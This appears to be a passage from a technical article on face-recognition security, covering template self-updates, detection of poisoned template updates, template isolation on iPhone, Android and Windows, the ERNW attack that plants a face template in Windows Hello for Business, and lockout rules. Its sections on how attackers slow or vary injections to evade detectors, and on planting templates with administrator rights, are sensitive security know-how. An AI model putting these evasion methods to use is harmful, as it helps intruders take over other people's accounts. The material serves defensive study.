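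Apple's passcode rule would produce this result. The brothers looked enough alike for the failures to be narrow, and each passcode entry served as confirmation that the face belonged to the phone's owner. The evidence is the brothers' own account, without a controlled repeat of the test or an examination of what the phone had stored. Still, unless the glasses alone made the difference, the sequence of rejection, passcode entries and acceptance is hard to explain without learning.

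iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* (2017) argued that this was no security failure, since anyone with the passcode already has more access than Face ID gives and can even reset it. That is true for as long as the person knows the passcode. But suppose Ana's sister learns the passcode, uses it after a few narrow failures, and Ana then changes it. The sister's face could go on opening the phone until the added data expires, and if the phone also learns from her successful unlocks, that could take a long time. Apple names resetting Face ID as an action that discards the additions, and does not mention changing the passcode. After sharing a passcode with a relative, it would be prudent to do both.

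In the other case, a 10-year-old boy, Ammar Malik, unlocked his mother's iPhone X. *Mom's iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old's Face* (Korosec, 2017) traces the story to the parents' video, a LinkedIn post and an interview with *Wired*. By their account, he picked up the phone just after his mother had set it up, and it unlocked at his first glance. The phone therefore had no earlier failed attempt to learn from, and the parents said that nobody ever entered the passcode after a failure.

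In a rough experiment, the mother registered her face again at the suggestion of *Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg, and the phone then refused her son. A few hours later she registered once more, indoors at night as she had the first time, and he got in again. MacRumors (2017), which reported these tests, concluded that because no passcode was involved, Face ID had never learned the boy's face. That conclusion overlooks the unsupervised updates, which could have added a sample of his face each time he unlocked the phone. But learning cannot explain his first success, or why he got in again after a new enrolment had replaced the old one.

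The more likely explanation is an ordinary false match, made easier by the boy's age and poor light at enrolment. The boy also unlocked his father's phone once but could not do it again, which suggests that his face was close to that phone's threshold for a match. Apple responded to the reports only by referring journalists to its security paper.

An update rule would have stopped the brother but not the boy. The limits in the one-dimensional example would not have helped the mother, because they all depend on the enrolled centre being correct. If the enrolment samples are poor enough to match someone else, the phone needs better samples or a lower threshold.

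### What other vendors document

Microsoft does not describe any automatic learning in Windows Hello. A user's profile can hold several sets of face data, and Microsoft advises an additional enrolment if users sometimes wear certain types of glasses, their faces have changed a lot, or they use the computer in strong sunlight. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips*, the "Improve recognition" option adds another template, while removing the face data and scanning again keeps only the latest scan. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Windows asks for the PIN or password before such an update.

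An attacker who can only stand in front of the camera therefore has no automatic updates to exploit. However, users have to notice the problem and act on it, and extra templates may raise the false accept rate. Microsoft tightens the threshold when more people enrol, but does not say whether it also does so when one person adds more templates.

Google's Pixel phones update their face models automatically. When Google added this feature to the Pixel 4 in December 2019, its notice said that images from unlocking were "occasionally used to create improved face models", as Engadget's *Pixel 4 gets improved Face Unlock and other surprise updates* (2019) reported. Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face*, which covers the Pixel 7 and later models, still says that the phone updates its face model during use. The page does not specify how close a match has to be, whether the phone ever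 requires a PIN before an update, or when old samples expire. After a big change in appearance, Google suggests deleting the model and enrolling again, which requires the PIN, pattern or password.

Samsung's *Use Facial recognition security on a Galaxy phone or tablet* describes an option to add an "alternative appearance" after a change of hairstyle, facial hair or make-up, which requires the user's PIN or other credential. *How to Use Face Recognition on a Galaxy Phone*, which covers models up to the Galaxy S26, recommends the same option to people whose looks change often. The first of these guides doesn't mention automatic updates, so it leaves unclear whether a Galaxy phone also learns from ordinary unlocks.

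Less has been published about devices other than phones and computers. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, which covers its Nest home cameras, says that recognition becomes more accurate over time and that the owner can delete a face profile. The cameras also use body size and clothing colour to recognise people whose faces are out of view. A wrong update on these cameras mostly leads to a wrong alert, which is less serious than unlocking a phone for the wrong person.

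Customers of a general cloud service such as Amazon Rekognition enrol the faces themselves, so the rule for replacing old images depends largely on the software they build around the service. A bank that adds each accepted selfie to a client's record has in effect built an unsupervised update, even if the service itself never learns. Published update rules are hard to find for access-control terminals, the face readers at office and factory doors, so a building manager would have to ask the maker whether a reader learns from daily use.

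Official requirements deal with enrolment more clearly than with updates. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules for Android 9 forbid a phone to add new biometrics until the user has confirmed or set a PIN, pattern or password. Google evidently does not count a fresh sample of an enrolled face as a new biometric, since Pixel phones learn during normal use. Biometric iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) is a draft for the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. It also requires a PIN, password or similar credential before enrolment, as well as samples of sufficient quality. But it defines a template as data drawn from enrolment samples, which excludes samples that a phone adds later.

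## Detecting poisoned updates

An update rule assesses each new sample by its position in feature space. A detector examines several updates together, or their effect on recognition, and undoes or stops the learning if the pattern resembles an attack. It therefore needs a property that poisoned updates have and genuine ones usually lack. Researchers have tried using fast movement of the template, a rise in errors, and successive updates that shift the template in the same direction.

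### Fast drift and rising errors

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015) proposed template sanitisation in *Adversarial biometric recognition*. Russu's thesis, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), describes it fully. After each update, the system compares the template's centre with its position k updates earlier. If the centre has moved by more than a distance s, the system restores the old centre, which cancels the last k updates. It can also alert an administrator. The method assumes that genuine updates move the centre in different directions and largely cancel out, while an attacker's updates add up.

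Each injection can move the centre of a fixed-window template by up to d/n, the learning distance divided by the number of samples. To catch an attacker who moves the centre as fast as possible, the sphere's radius s must be smaller than k × d/n, the furthest the centre can move in k injections. Russu tested the method on one attacker and one victim, and the system detected the attack after four injections and restored an earlier centre. One pair is weak evidence, and the test did not measure how often the method cancels useful updates.

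The one-dimensional example, with Ana at 0, the attacker at 1.8 and a learning limit of 1.0, shows how that can happen. Suppose each update moves the average a tenth of the way to the new sample, and the phone allows a drift of 0.3 over four updates. An attacker who injects samples at the learning limit moves the average by 0.4 in four injections, so the phone detects the attack at the fourth. But if new glasses and a haircut put Ana at 0.9, her own first four updates move the average by 0.31. The phone cancels them, then cancels each later set of four for the same reason, so the template never adapts.

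In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) used false rejections to detect poisoning. They studied anomaly detectors for web requests, which average past samples much as a template does. The system sets aside some normal samples, never learns from them, and regularly checks what share of them it rejects. If that share passes a limit, the system reloads an earlier safe state and stops updating for a while. This assumes that poisoning moves the average away from the normal samples, so the system starts to reject them.

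In one experiment, the program started with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 500 held-out requests were enough to monitor the rate against a limit of 0.5%. The researchers also suggest storing new samples for a period such as 24 hours and learning from them only after measuring the error rate.

Neither condition holds well for faces. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a login system has no held-out set for each user, and that their attack barely raised the victim's false reject rate. A phone could set aside ten enrolment images, but it could not measure an increase smaller than ten percentage points. In the one-dimensional example, the system accepts the attacker's bare face soon after the average passes 0.8, but held-out samples at 0 still pass until the average reaches 1.0.

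Error monitoring works better for systems that discard old samples, because attacks on these systems soon lock the victim out. But held-out images go out of date. If the owner's face really changes, errors on the old images rise and the system stops updating when it needs to adapt.

### Updates that pull in the same direction

Lovisotto and colleagues designed a detector for attacks that leave the error rates almost unchanged. An attacker's samples all have to pull the template towards the same place, his own face. For each new sample x, the detector takes the difference u = c − x, where c is the template's centre. It then computes the cosine of the angle between two successive differences:

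**cos θ = (u₁ · u₂) / (|u₁| × |u₂|)**

This is the cosine similarity that systems use to compare faces, but the formula divides by the lengths |u₁| and |u₂| because the differences do not have length 1. A value near 1 means both samples lie in nearly the same direction from the centre. The detector flags a pair whose cosine is above a threshold.

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that two poisoned samples give the differences (3, 1) and (2, 1). The products add up to 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the lengths are 3.16 and 2.24, so the cosine is 7/7.07 = 0.99. Two genuine samples with differences (3, 1) and (−1, 2) give a cosine of −1/7.07 = −0.14. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and with that many dimensions unrelated differences are usually close to right angles to each other, so two that point in nearly the same direction are easy to notice.

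To test the detector on genuine updates that might look suspicious, the researchers used Google's image-labelling service to find photographs in which the victims had facial hair, wore glasses or sunglasses, or turned their heads, and a separate program to estimate age. They built each update sequence from photographs that shared one condition, such as a beard or the same three-year age range, and put the photographs in random order. This gave 1,132,994 genuine updates to compare with the poisoned sequences from their 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim. The table gives the detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the share of genuine updates it flags equals the share of poisoned updates it misses.

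| What the genuine updates had in common | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age range | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Head position | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All of these together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

With the threshold set at the equal error rate for all conditions together, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, the first point with two poisoned samples to compare. The system then removed them. At that stage, a system that compares new images with a plain average accepted the attacker's bare face in fewer than 6% of attempts. If the system instead compares new images with the nearest stored sample, many attackers succeed after a single injection, before there is a pair to compare.

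The 99% is also higher than expected from the table, since a detector that misses 5% to 8% of poisoned pairs should miss about the same share of attacks at the second injection. Lovisotto and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the first two injections may point in more similar directions than later ones.

Beards and sunglasses cause false alarms because they also shift a face's embedding in a consistent direction. In the researchers' plot of one victim's embeddings, the photographs with a moustache formed a separate group. If the template comes from clean-shaven images, every sample with the moustache lies towards that group, so successive differences point in a similar direction, as they would in an attack. Lovisotto and colleagues raise the same objection to template sanitisation, since such a group may lie outside the permitted sphere.

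Sunglasses have the strongest effect. The researchers think this is because sunglasses are rarer than other variations in the training photographs, so the networks have not learned to ignore them. Training a network on more faces with sunglasses might reduce these false alarms without changing the detector.

The detector's task could be easier or harder in ordinary use than in this test. People who wear sunglasses only outdoors would produce mixed sequences with fewer aligned pairs. But two unlocks a minute apart usually share the same light, head position and accessories, so they may be more alike than photographs in random order.

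A manufacturer would also have to set the threshold for its own network. A threshold chosen on FaceNet worked almost equally well on ResNet-50, but one chosen on VGG16 raised the detector's false reject rate on ResNet-50 to 13.9% overall and 27.0% for glasses.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 7% of genuine updates. If Ana's phone makes thirty updates, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

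**1 − 0.93³⁰ = 0.89**

In practice the false alarms would cluster, because someone who has just started wearing sunglasses would set off several in a row while other people set off none. The average would still be about two false alarms in thirty updates.

Almost all alarms would be false because attacks are rare. If, for illustration, one update in 100,000 were malicious, the detector would have a 93% chance of catching it but would also flag about 7,000 of the 99,999 genuine updates. Only about one alarm in 7,500 would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 genuine updates. Lovisotto and colleagues do not report how many attacks their detector would catch at that rate.

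The effect of a false alarm depends on what the phone does next. If it only discards the new sample, the alarm hardly affects Ana. The phone has already unlocked, she sees no message, and the phone will collect another sample the next time she picks it up. Even if the phone discards both samples in a flagged pair, it loses only about 14% of genuine updates at a 7% false alarm rate. For someone in sunglasses, the false alarm rate is 14% and the loss is about 26%. These losses make the template adapt a little more slowly. Each false alarm does more harm with template sanitisation, which cancels a whole run of updates.

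If an alarm locked the phone and asked for a PIN, Ana would have to enter it about twice in every thirty unlocks, and she would probably switch face recognition off. Sending alerts to a person doesn't work much better. In an office where 1,000 people each pass a face reader four times a day, and the reader learns every time, a 7% false alarm rate would send the security desk 280 false alerts a day, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

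A phone could also hold a flagged sample until the owner next enters a PIN and shows a similar face. This would turn a doubtful unsupervised update into a supervised one, and would help an owner who has grown a beard without requiring any extra steps.

However, discarding a sample does not undo the unlock it triggered, so the detector only stops a disguised attacker from making his access permanent.

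### Attackers who slow down or vary their samples

The tests by Russu and by Lovisotto and colleagues used attackers who did not account for the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can adapt to it.

Template sanitisation limits how fast the template can move, but the sphere moves with it, so an attacker can still get through by taking small enough steps. Russu acknowledges this but expects it to require many more injections. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker needs only 12 injections instead of 9 if he places each sample 0.7 from the average instead of 1.0. The average then moves 0.28 in four updates, just inside the limit of 0.3. A limit of 0.1 would raise the number of injections to 33, but would also cancel many more of Ana's own updates.

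The angular detector compares only consecutive updates. If the attacker waits for Ana to unlock the phone between his injections, each of his samples is paired with one of hers, and the directions usually differ. The phone could compare every new sample with the last ten, but if each comparison has a 7% false alarm rate and errors are independent, it would flag about half of all genuine updates.

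An attacker could also vary the direction of his samples. Suppose his face lies along (1, 0) from the centre, and his two samples are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The cosine between them is −0.28, so the detector would not flag them. The sideways movements cancel, and the template still moves towards him at 60% of the speed of a direct attack. This would be difficult in practice, because he would have to control his embedding in several directions at once with something worn on his face. Nobody appears to have tested it on a face recognition system, so the figure of 99% applies only to attackers who move directly towards their target.

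Waiting has a cost for the attacker too, because Ana's unlocks pull the template back. Kloft and Laskov calculated how much. Let ν (nu) be the share of samples that come from the attacker, and measure distance in thresholds. Each of his samples pushes the average forward by 1/n, and each of Ana's pulls it back by D/n, where D is how far it has moved so far. The two effects balance at:

**D = ν / (1 − ν)**

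On average, the template cannot drift further than this, however long the attack lasts. The attacker in the example has to move the average by 0.8 before the phone accepts his bare face, so he must supply at least 44% of the samples. If he and Ana take turns, he supplies half and gets in after 16 injections, without exceeding the limit of 0.3 in four updates. If Ana unlocks the phone twice for each of his injections, the average settles around 0.5 and he generally fails. A typical stranger, who starts about 1.5 thresholds away, would need to supply a third of the samples.

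In Kloft and Laskov's experiments on web traffic, the formula predicted the outcome closely. For one attack, it predicted that the attacker would need to supply at least 15.2% of the samples, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The formula assumes that the system keeps learning from genuine samples. If the average moves so far that the system starts to reject genuine samples, the attacker's share of the samples it learns from rises and the drift speeds up. Monitoring errors on held-out samples is meant to stop the drift before that point.

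A phone that its owner unlocks dozens of times a day is well protected against an attacker with only occasional access. The detectors are good at catching fast injection, and the owner's own unlocks undo slow injection. The protection is weaker for a door reader that an employee uses once a day, and for an account whose owner rarely logs in. This protection is absent if the system compares new images with the nearest stored sample, because the owner's unlocks do not move the attacker's sample. Making added samples expire helps in that case.

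### Later detectors and use in products

Later work on detecting poisoned updates has mostly dealt with other kinds of data. In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, Li, Baird and Lin (2022) trained a neural network called Guardian to tell attacked voice accounts from normal ones. It was about 95% accurate, compared with 60% for earlier methods. Because Guardian classifies whole accounts, it may depend less than the angular detector on the order in which samples arrive. But an error rate near 5% still leads to the same base-rate problem if few accounts are under attack.

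*Learn to Adapt* (2022), which covers security data in general, adds up drift over successive time windows and considers attackers who spread their samples across those windows. This is closer to what is needed against a patient attacker, but the method was not designed for face templates. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of biometric logins, describes a later poisoning attack on self-updating fingerprint systems that cut authentication performance by 42.86%. For faces, it cites work by Lovisotto and colleagues as evidence that a detector is needed.

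Recent research on face recognition has focused on the network and on single inputs. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) looks for triggers that activate backdoors in trained models. Kilany and Mahfouz divide defences into those that change the network's training and those that detect or clean altered images. Neither kind of defence monitors how a stored template changes over time.

*Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026) describes a self-updating system that improves accuracy by 7 to 27 percentage points on faces turned at least 15 degrees to the side. The system adds new embeddings unless they are almost identical to stored ones, never removes the enrolment template, and discards the oldest additions once it holds 30 samples. The last two rules protect the owner's original record and limit how long an addition lasts, but none of the three checks for poisoning. The rule against near-duplicates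 favours samples that differ from the stored ones, as poisoned samples are likely to.

No product is publicly known to use one of these detectors. Apple and Google describe automatic updates to their phones' face data without mentioning a check for poisoned sequences, though either company could run one without announcing it. The code Lovisotto and Eberz released is for repeating their experiments and relies on software from around 2018. The angular test would be easy to add, since it needs only the template's centre, the last two samples and one short calculation.

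## Isolating templates and matching from the rest of the device

Update rules and detectors examine only the samples that arrive through the camera. An attacker who can write to the template storage can bypass them all by replacing Ana's template with his own in a single step. Template isolation defends against this by keeping the templates and the matching program in hardware or memory that the rest of the device cannot read or alter.

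Isolation has to stop an attacker from reading templates, writing templates and feeding the matcher false camera data. If he reads Ana's template, she can't change her face as she could a stolen PIN, and the stolen embedding can help someone build an image that the network accepts as hers. If he can write to her template, he can make it match his own face and log in without a disguise from then on. If he can feed the matcher false camera data, he can send it a recording of Ana, which it will correctly match to her, without changing the template.

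The result of the comparison also needs protection. A program that can change "no match" to "match" before the result reaches the lock screen can bypass the other protections.

An operating system already keeps ordinary apps away from face templates. Isolation is meant to protect the templates and the matching process even when an attacker has administrator rights or has taken over the operating system.

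### Three designs

An iPhone matches faces in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of its chip. The Secure Enclave encrypts the templates it stores and contains the neural network hardware that turns new images into embeddings.

The camera signs its images so that the enclave can check where they came from, but the signature alone would not stop someone from replaying an old recording signed by the same camera. The camera also randomises the order of its flat images and depth maps, and projects a dot pattern specific to the device. Apple describes both as measures against digital and physical fakes. A recording from an earlier unlock, or from another phone, should therefore not match the expected order or dot pattern.

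Apple describes the connection in more detail for its fingerprint reader, Touch ID. The factory installs a different shared key in each pair of sensor and enclave, and the two use it to agree on a fresh key for each session. The main processor passes the fingerprint data along but cannot read it.

Android runs on phones from many manufacturers, so Google sets rules instead of prescribing one design. The isolated environment is usually a Trusted Execution Environment (TEE), a separate mode of the main processor with its own memory, or it can be a separate security chip. In Classes 2 and 3, the phone must capture, enrol and recognise faces inside the isolated environment. The phone may keep the template files in ordinary storage if it encrypts them with a key that only the TEE can access.

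Encryption alone would not stop templates from being swapped between users of the same phone. If one device key encrypts everybody's templates, a file copied from one user's folder to another's still decrypts correctly. The signature that Google requires on each template prevents the copied file from being used.

Android's minimum list of fields for this signature does not include a date or version number. Suppose Ana deletes a former partner's face from her phone, but he has kept a copy of the old file. If he can write it back, its signature will still be valid. To reject the file, the phone needs a separate record, inside the isolated environment, of which templates are current.

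Google also tells manufacturers to let only the isolated environment access the sensor's connection. It says they should enforce this restriction in hardware where possible, and with SELinux, a set of access rules within Android. The main operating system enforces SELinux, so an attacker who controls that system's kernel could bypass those rules.

Isolation is harder on a Windows computer, where the user often has administrator rights and the camera may plug into a USB port. Microsoft addresses this with Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), which relies on a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath Windows and controls which software can use which parts of memory. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes the underlying technology as a secure environment, separate from the traditional Windows environment, for storing sensitive data and running cryptographic operations.

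With ESS on, a face login works as follows, according to Microsoft:

1. The hypervisor reserves regions of memory that only programs in the isolated environment can access.
2. It allows the camera to write its images straight into those regions.
3. The matching program, which also runs in isolation, compares the images with the stored template. Between logins the template sits on the disk, encrypted with keys that exist only in the isolated environment.
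4. If the face matches, the isolated software uses a secure channel to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that guards cryptographic keys, and authorises it to use the owner's login key.

The last step protects the match result. Ordinary Windows software cannot send the TPM a false approval, because the isolated software sets up its channel to the TPM with information it receives from the TPM during startup.

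| | iPhone | Android, Classes 2 and 3 | Windows with ESS | Windows without ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where matching runs | Secure Enclave | TEE or security chip | Memory that the hypervisor reserves | An ordinary Windows service |
| Who can decrypt templates | The enclave | The isolated environment | The isolated environment | Any local administrator |
| How camera data travels | The camera signs it | Over a restricted connection | Straight into reserved memory | Through ordinary Windows |

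### Planting a face in Windows Hello for Business

Windows Hello for Business is Microsoft's main system for logging in to company networks without a password. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business*, a series of posts on the blog of the German security firm ERNW, traces a face login without Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), the feature that isolates templates and matching. The Windows Biometric Service compares the camera image with its template database and finds the account linked to the matching template. It then issues a ticket that allows another part of Windows to decrypt some stored data. Those data unlock a private key in the TPM, which uses the key to sign a message. The company's server accepts the signature as proof of the user's identity.

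The key is well protected, but the TPM takes no part in comparing faces. It signs for whichever account the biometric service has picked.

Researchers had already broken this chain at other points. In 2021 they used a USB device that posed as a camera and sent false infrared images, and Microsoft responded with a setting that lets administrators restrict external cameras. In 2024 Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed that a local administrator could decrypt the data that unlocks the login key, then log in as any enrolled user without showing the camera a face.

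ERNW researchers Till Osswald and Baptiste David found in 2025 that the template database was also open to local administrators. In their first demonstration, two people enrolled on the same computer, and after the researchers altered the database, each person's face opened the other's account, as Insinuator describes. In an improved version, the attacker did not need to enrol on that computer. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, David logged in with his face. Osswald then put a template he had made on another machine into the database and unlocked David's computer with his own face, The Register reported.

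The attack works only if the attacker has administrator rights on the computer, the victim has enrolled a face there, and ESS is off. The attacker does not need the victim's PIN, a photograph of the victim or a disguise.

The attack gives an intruder more than the administrator rights that the first condition requires. Those rights let him read most files on one machine and install spyware there, while a planted template lets him into the victim's account on the company network. A technician who maintains the finance director's laptop but has few network privileges of his own would gain much more access this way. He could also log in while she is away, without waiting to hijack a session that she has opened.

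ERNW did this work for the BSI, which published the full report of about 170 pages in July 2026 as the first from its "Windows dissected" project. According to Insinuator's summary, the report covers the whole path from the login screen through the biometric service and the database format to the network login. ERNW tested Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021, according to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026). Details may differ in Windows 11, but any version that matches faces outside an isolated environment would have the same underlying weakness.

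### Why encrypting the database did not help

Windows encrypts the templates and gives each database its own random key. But it has to decrypt the database whenever someone looks at the camera, before that person has typed anything secret. Everything needed to recover the key must therefore already be on the computer, where a local administrator can also find it.

The database also contains a hash, a short checksum that changes if the contents change. The hash detects accidental damage, but it doesn't prevent deliberate changes from passing the check. Calculating it requires no secret, so anyone who can alter the contents, such as an administrator, can also calculate a new hash to match.

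Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* lists moving the templates into the TPM as a possible fix. ERNW's explanation gives good reasons to doubt it. TPMs have little storage, and the matching program would still have to fetch the templates without supplying a secret, so an administrator could do the same. Encrypting the templates with a key held in the TPM would solve the storage problem but not the access problem. ESS avoids the access problem because it isolates both the templates and the program that uses them.

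The alternative to isolation is to derive the key from something that is not on the computer. Windows can do this with a PIN but not directly with a face, because two images of the same face never give exactly the same numbers, and a key with a single wrong digit is useless. Biometric cryptosystems try to solve this with error-correcting codes, which recover the same key from any sample close enough to the original. ERNW considers this the only real solution without isolation, but says it would require a massive overhaul of Windows Hello.

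Even then, guessing the key would be only as hard as matching a face by chance. If the system tolerates enough variation to give a FAR of 1 in 100,000, Microsoft's stated limit for Windows Hello, an attacker with a copy of the database would need about 100,000 photographs of strangers on average to find one that recovers the key, which is also the number of possible five-digit PINs. The attacker could try them quickly on his own computer unless the design also included a chip that limited guesses.

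### The BSI's advice on PINs

The BSI recommends turning on ESS. Famesystems' *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that, when ESS is off, the BSI considers a sufficiently long PIN, with the TPM limiting guesses, safer in some respects than a face login. Osswald and David went further and advised companies without ESS to switch biometrics off.

This comparison concerns an attacker who is a local administrator. Windows Hello for Business remains effective against phishing and stolen passwords. An administrator may also be able to get Ana's PIN by installing software that records it, but he has to wait for her to type it, whereas he can plant a template without her.

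The BSI's advice also depends on the TPM's limit on guesses, which a team at TU Berlin has since bypassed on two laptops. idw's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that the researchers opened each computer and used cheap hardware of their own to reset the TPM's long-term memory, so that it no longer limited their guesses. The TPM normally allows one guess every ten minutes, but they reached 4.14 a minute against a Windows Hello PIN on an HP laptop with an AMD processor, and 34.1 a minute against the PIN for BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, on a Framework laptop with an Intel processor.

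The table gives the time needed to try every PIN of a given length at each of these speeds.

| PIN length | Limit working | 4.14 guesses a minute | 34.1 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,900 years | 46 years | 5.6 years |

The TU Berlin team recommends at least eight digits for a new PIN, while Microsoft now recommends at least six for Windows Hello. Six digits would delay a determined thief for less than six months at the slower speed. AMD confirmed the flaw and announced firmware updates for release between November 2026 and February 2027. Intel attributed the problem to another company's memory chip.

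The two PIN findings concern different attackers. The TU Berlin attack requires physical possession of the computer and time to take it apart, while the ERNW attack requires administrator rights. A four-digit PIN may therefore be a reasonable defence against a dishonest technician but a poor one against a thief.

The BSI also recommends that only one person enrol on each device, so that an administrator who uses the computer finds no other people's records to take over. This does not protect the enrolled person if somebody else gains administrator rights, because the attacker can bring his own template from another machine. The rule mainly limits how many accounts are exposed when a single computer is compromised.

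### Microsoft's response, and what ESS leaves open

ERNW reported its findings to Microsoft but did not expect a change to ordinary Windows Hello. Microsoft had left similar problems unfixed, and it already offered ESS. Biometric Update reports that ESS blocks the attack by default, though not every computer has the hardware for it. Microsoft did not immediately answer The Register's inquiry about the findings.

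Microsoft has since announced two changes that may help, although neither protects the template database. In November 2026, it said in *Expand passwordless access with confidence* that users will have to enter their PIN after a restart before they can unlock the device with their face. Microsoft presents this rule as a way to make signing in more predictable, but if Windows applies it to every account, a planted template would also be useless after a restart until the victim had typed her PIN. New event logs also record whether someone unlocked the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, so a company could notice a face login while the employee was on holiday.

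Switching to ESS should remove any template an attacker has already planted, because Windows deletes existing enrolments during the upgrade and everyone has to enrol again. The protection lasts only while ESS stays on, and users can turn it off to use an external camera, which ESS does not support.

ESS changes where the matching happens, but it doesn't make the matcher more selective. The BSI's testers enrolled and logged in with a facial mask. When people enrolled wearing accessories such as scarves and glasses, Windows later accepted someone else in their place. Moving the same matching program into protected memory would not by itself prevent either error.

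### Encrypted and cancellable templates on servers

A bank or a police force may keep thousands or millions of templates in a database that its own administrators maintain. Ordinary encryption protects the database if someone steals a disk or a backup. It gives much less protection against an intruder on the running server because the server, like Windows, needs the key to compare faces.

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compare face templates without decrypting them. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers, and the similarity of two embeddings is a sum of products, so the server can calculate an encrypted score from encrypted templates. A separate machine holds the secret key and decrypts only the score. The calculation is much slower than an ordinary comparison, which matters most when searching a large gallery.

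A cancellable template is a scrambled version of the embedding that the operator can replace after a theft. The scrambling depends on a key and leaves the similarity between two embeddings unchanged, provided that both went through the same process. Ana's template in the first section was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and her good image was (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Suppose the key is an instruction to reverse the order of the numbers and change the sign of the middle one:

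**template: (0.6, 0.8, 0) → (0, −0.8, 0.6)**

**image: (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) → (0.48, −0.36, 0.8)**

The similarity is 0 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.768, the same as before. If a thief copies the scrambled template, the bank can choose a new key, such as one that changes only the sign of the first number. Ana's record becomes (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and its similarity to the stolen version is −0.64, so the stolen version no longer works. A real system would apply the same principle to hundreds of numbers, mixed in a far more complicated way.

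This scrambling is reversible, so a thief who has both the key and the record can recover Ana's original embedding. To prevent this, other methods discard information, for instance by keeping only the sign of each number after mixing, which makes the comparison less accurate.

All of these methods keep the contents of templates secret, but an intruder can attack their integrity by replacing a template without learning what any template contains. Suppose he has an account at Ana's bank and can write to its database. If every account uses the same key, he can copy his encrypted record over hers, and the server will accept his face as Ana's. With many forms of homomorphic encryption, he does not need an account, because the encryption key is public and he can use it to encrypt his own template.

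To protect integrity, the bank has to sign each template together with the account number and a version number, much as Android binds a template to one user. The signing key belongs in separate hardware that signs a template only after a proper enrolment. If the server's software can get any record signed, an intruder who controls that software can too. Giving each account its own scrambling key also helps, because a record copied into another account no longer matches the face it was made from.

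Templates can leak information through match scores even when they are kept secret. Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon Rekognition used only the scores the service returned to customers, so encrypting the templates would not have stopped it.

### Poisoned samples use the authorised route

Isolation blocks an attacker who tries to write to the storage directly, but template poisoning works through the camera and the device's own update routine. If a disguised attacker passes the liveness and matching checks, the device adds the attacker's sample to the template, encrypts the result and signs it with the correct key. The valid signature confirms that the authorised program wrote the template, but not whose face was in front of the camera.

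Devices that update their templates often are the most exposed to poisoning. Apple's Vision Pro headset, which recognises the iris instead of the face, updates its template after every successful unlock. Windows Hello has no documented automatic updates, so a poisoned sample cannot enter its template this way, even without ESS.

The rules that limit poisoning depend on isolation. An attacker who could rewrite the enrolled centre, or the weight given to the enrolment samples, would bypass those rules, so the phone has to store both where an attacker cannot reach them.

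Isolation also makes a poisoned template harder to detect. Neither Ana nor a security company she hires can read the template to see how much it has changed since she enrolled. Any check for drift has to run inside the isolated environment, and usually only the manufacturer can add one there.

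## Lockout after failed attempts

Isolation keeps an attacker away from the stored template, but he can still show the camera faces or fakes until the system accepts one. Lockout limits how many times or for how long he can try, which matters because no liveness check stops every fake. Eurosmart (2021), an association of digital security companies, told the BSI that a biometric system can hardly resist every attack above the "enhanced basic" grade of difficulty.

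### Four kinds of limit

A delay makes the user wait after a number of failures, then lets them try again. A hard limit turns face recognition off until the user enters a PIN. A time limit also requires the PIN, but after a set period, even if nobody has failed. With an account limit, a server counts each customer's failures and disables the login method when there are too many.

Face ID has a hard limit of five failures. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* adds that the phone may offer the passcode screen sooner for convenience. The phone also requires the passcode after a restart, after a remote lock command, and in two situations that depend on time:

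- Nobody has unlocked the phone for 48 hours.
- Nobody has used the passcode to unlock it for 156 hours (six and a half days), and Face ID has not unlocked it in the last four hours.

If Ana typed her passcode this morning and a thief then takes her phone, he has 48 hours from her last unlock to make five attempts with real or fake faces. If she last typed it a week ago, he has only four hours from her last unlock. She can block further attempts immediately by marking the phone as lost, as Apple advises.

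Android's rules depend on the class of the sensor. The Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Definition* for Android 17 requires every phone to ask for the PIN, pattern or password after at most 20 failed trials, with at least 90 seconds of waiting. It strongly recommends a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures. Four groups of five trials, separated by three 30-second pauses, add up to the same 20 trials and 90 seconds.

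Classes 1 and 2, whose sensors may accept more fakes, have tighter limits. The phone must require the PIN or a Class 3 biometric after three failures or four idle hours, and the PIN itself at least every 24 hours. Class 3 sensors are exempt from these rules and need a PIN only every 72 hours.

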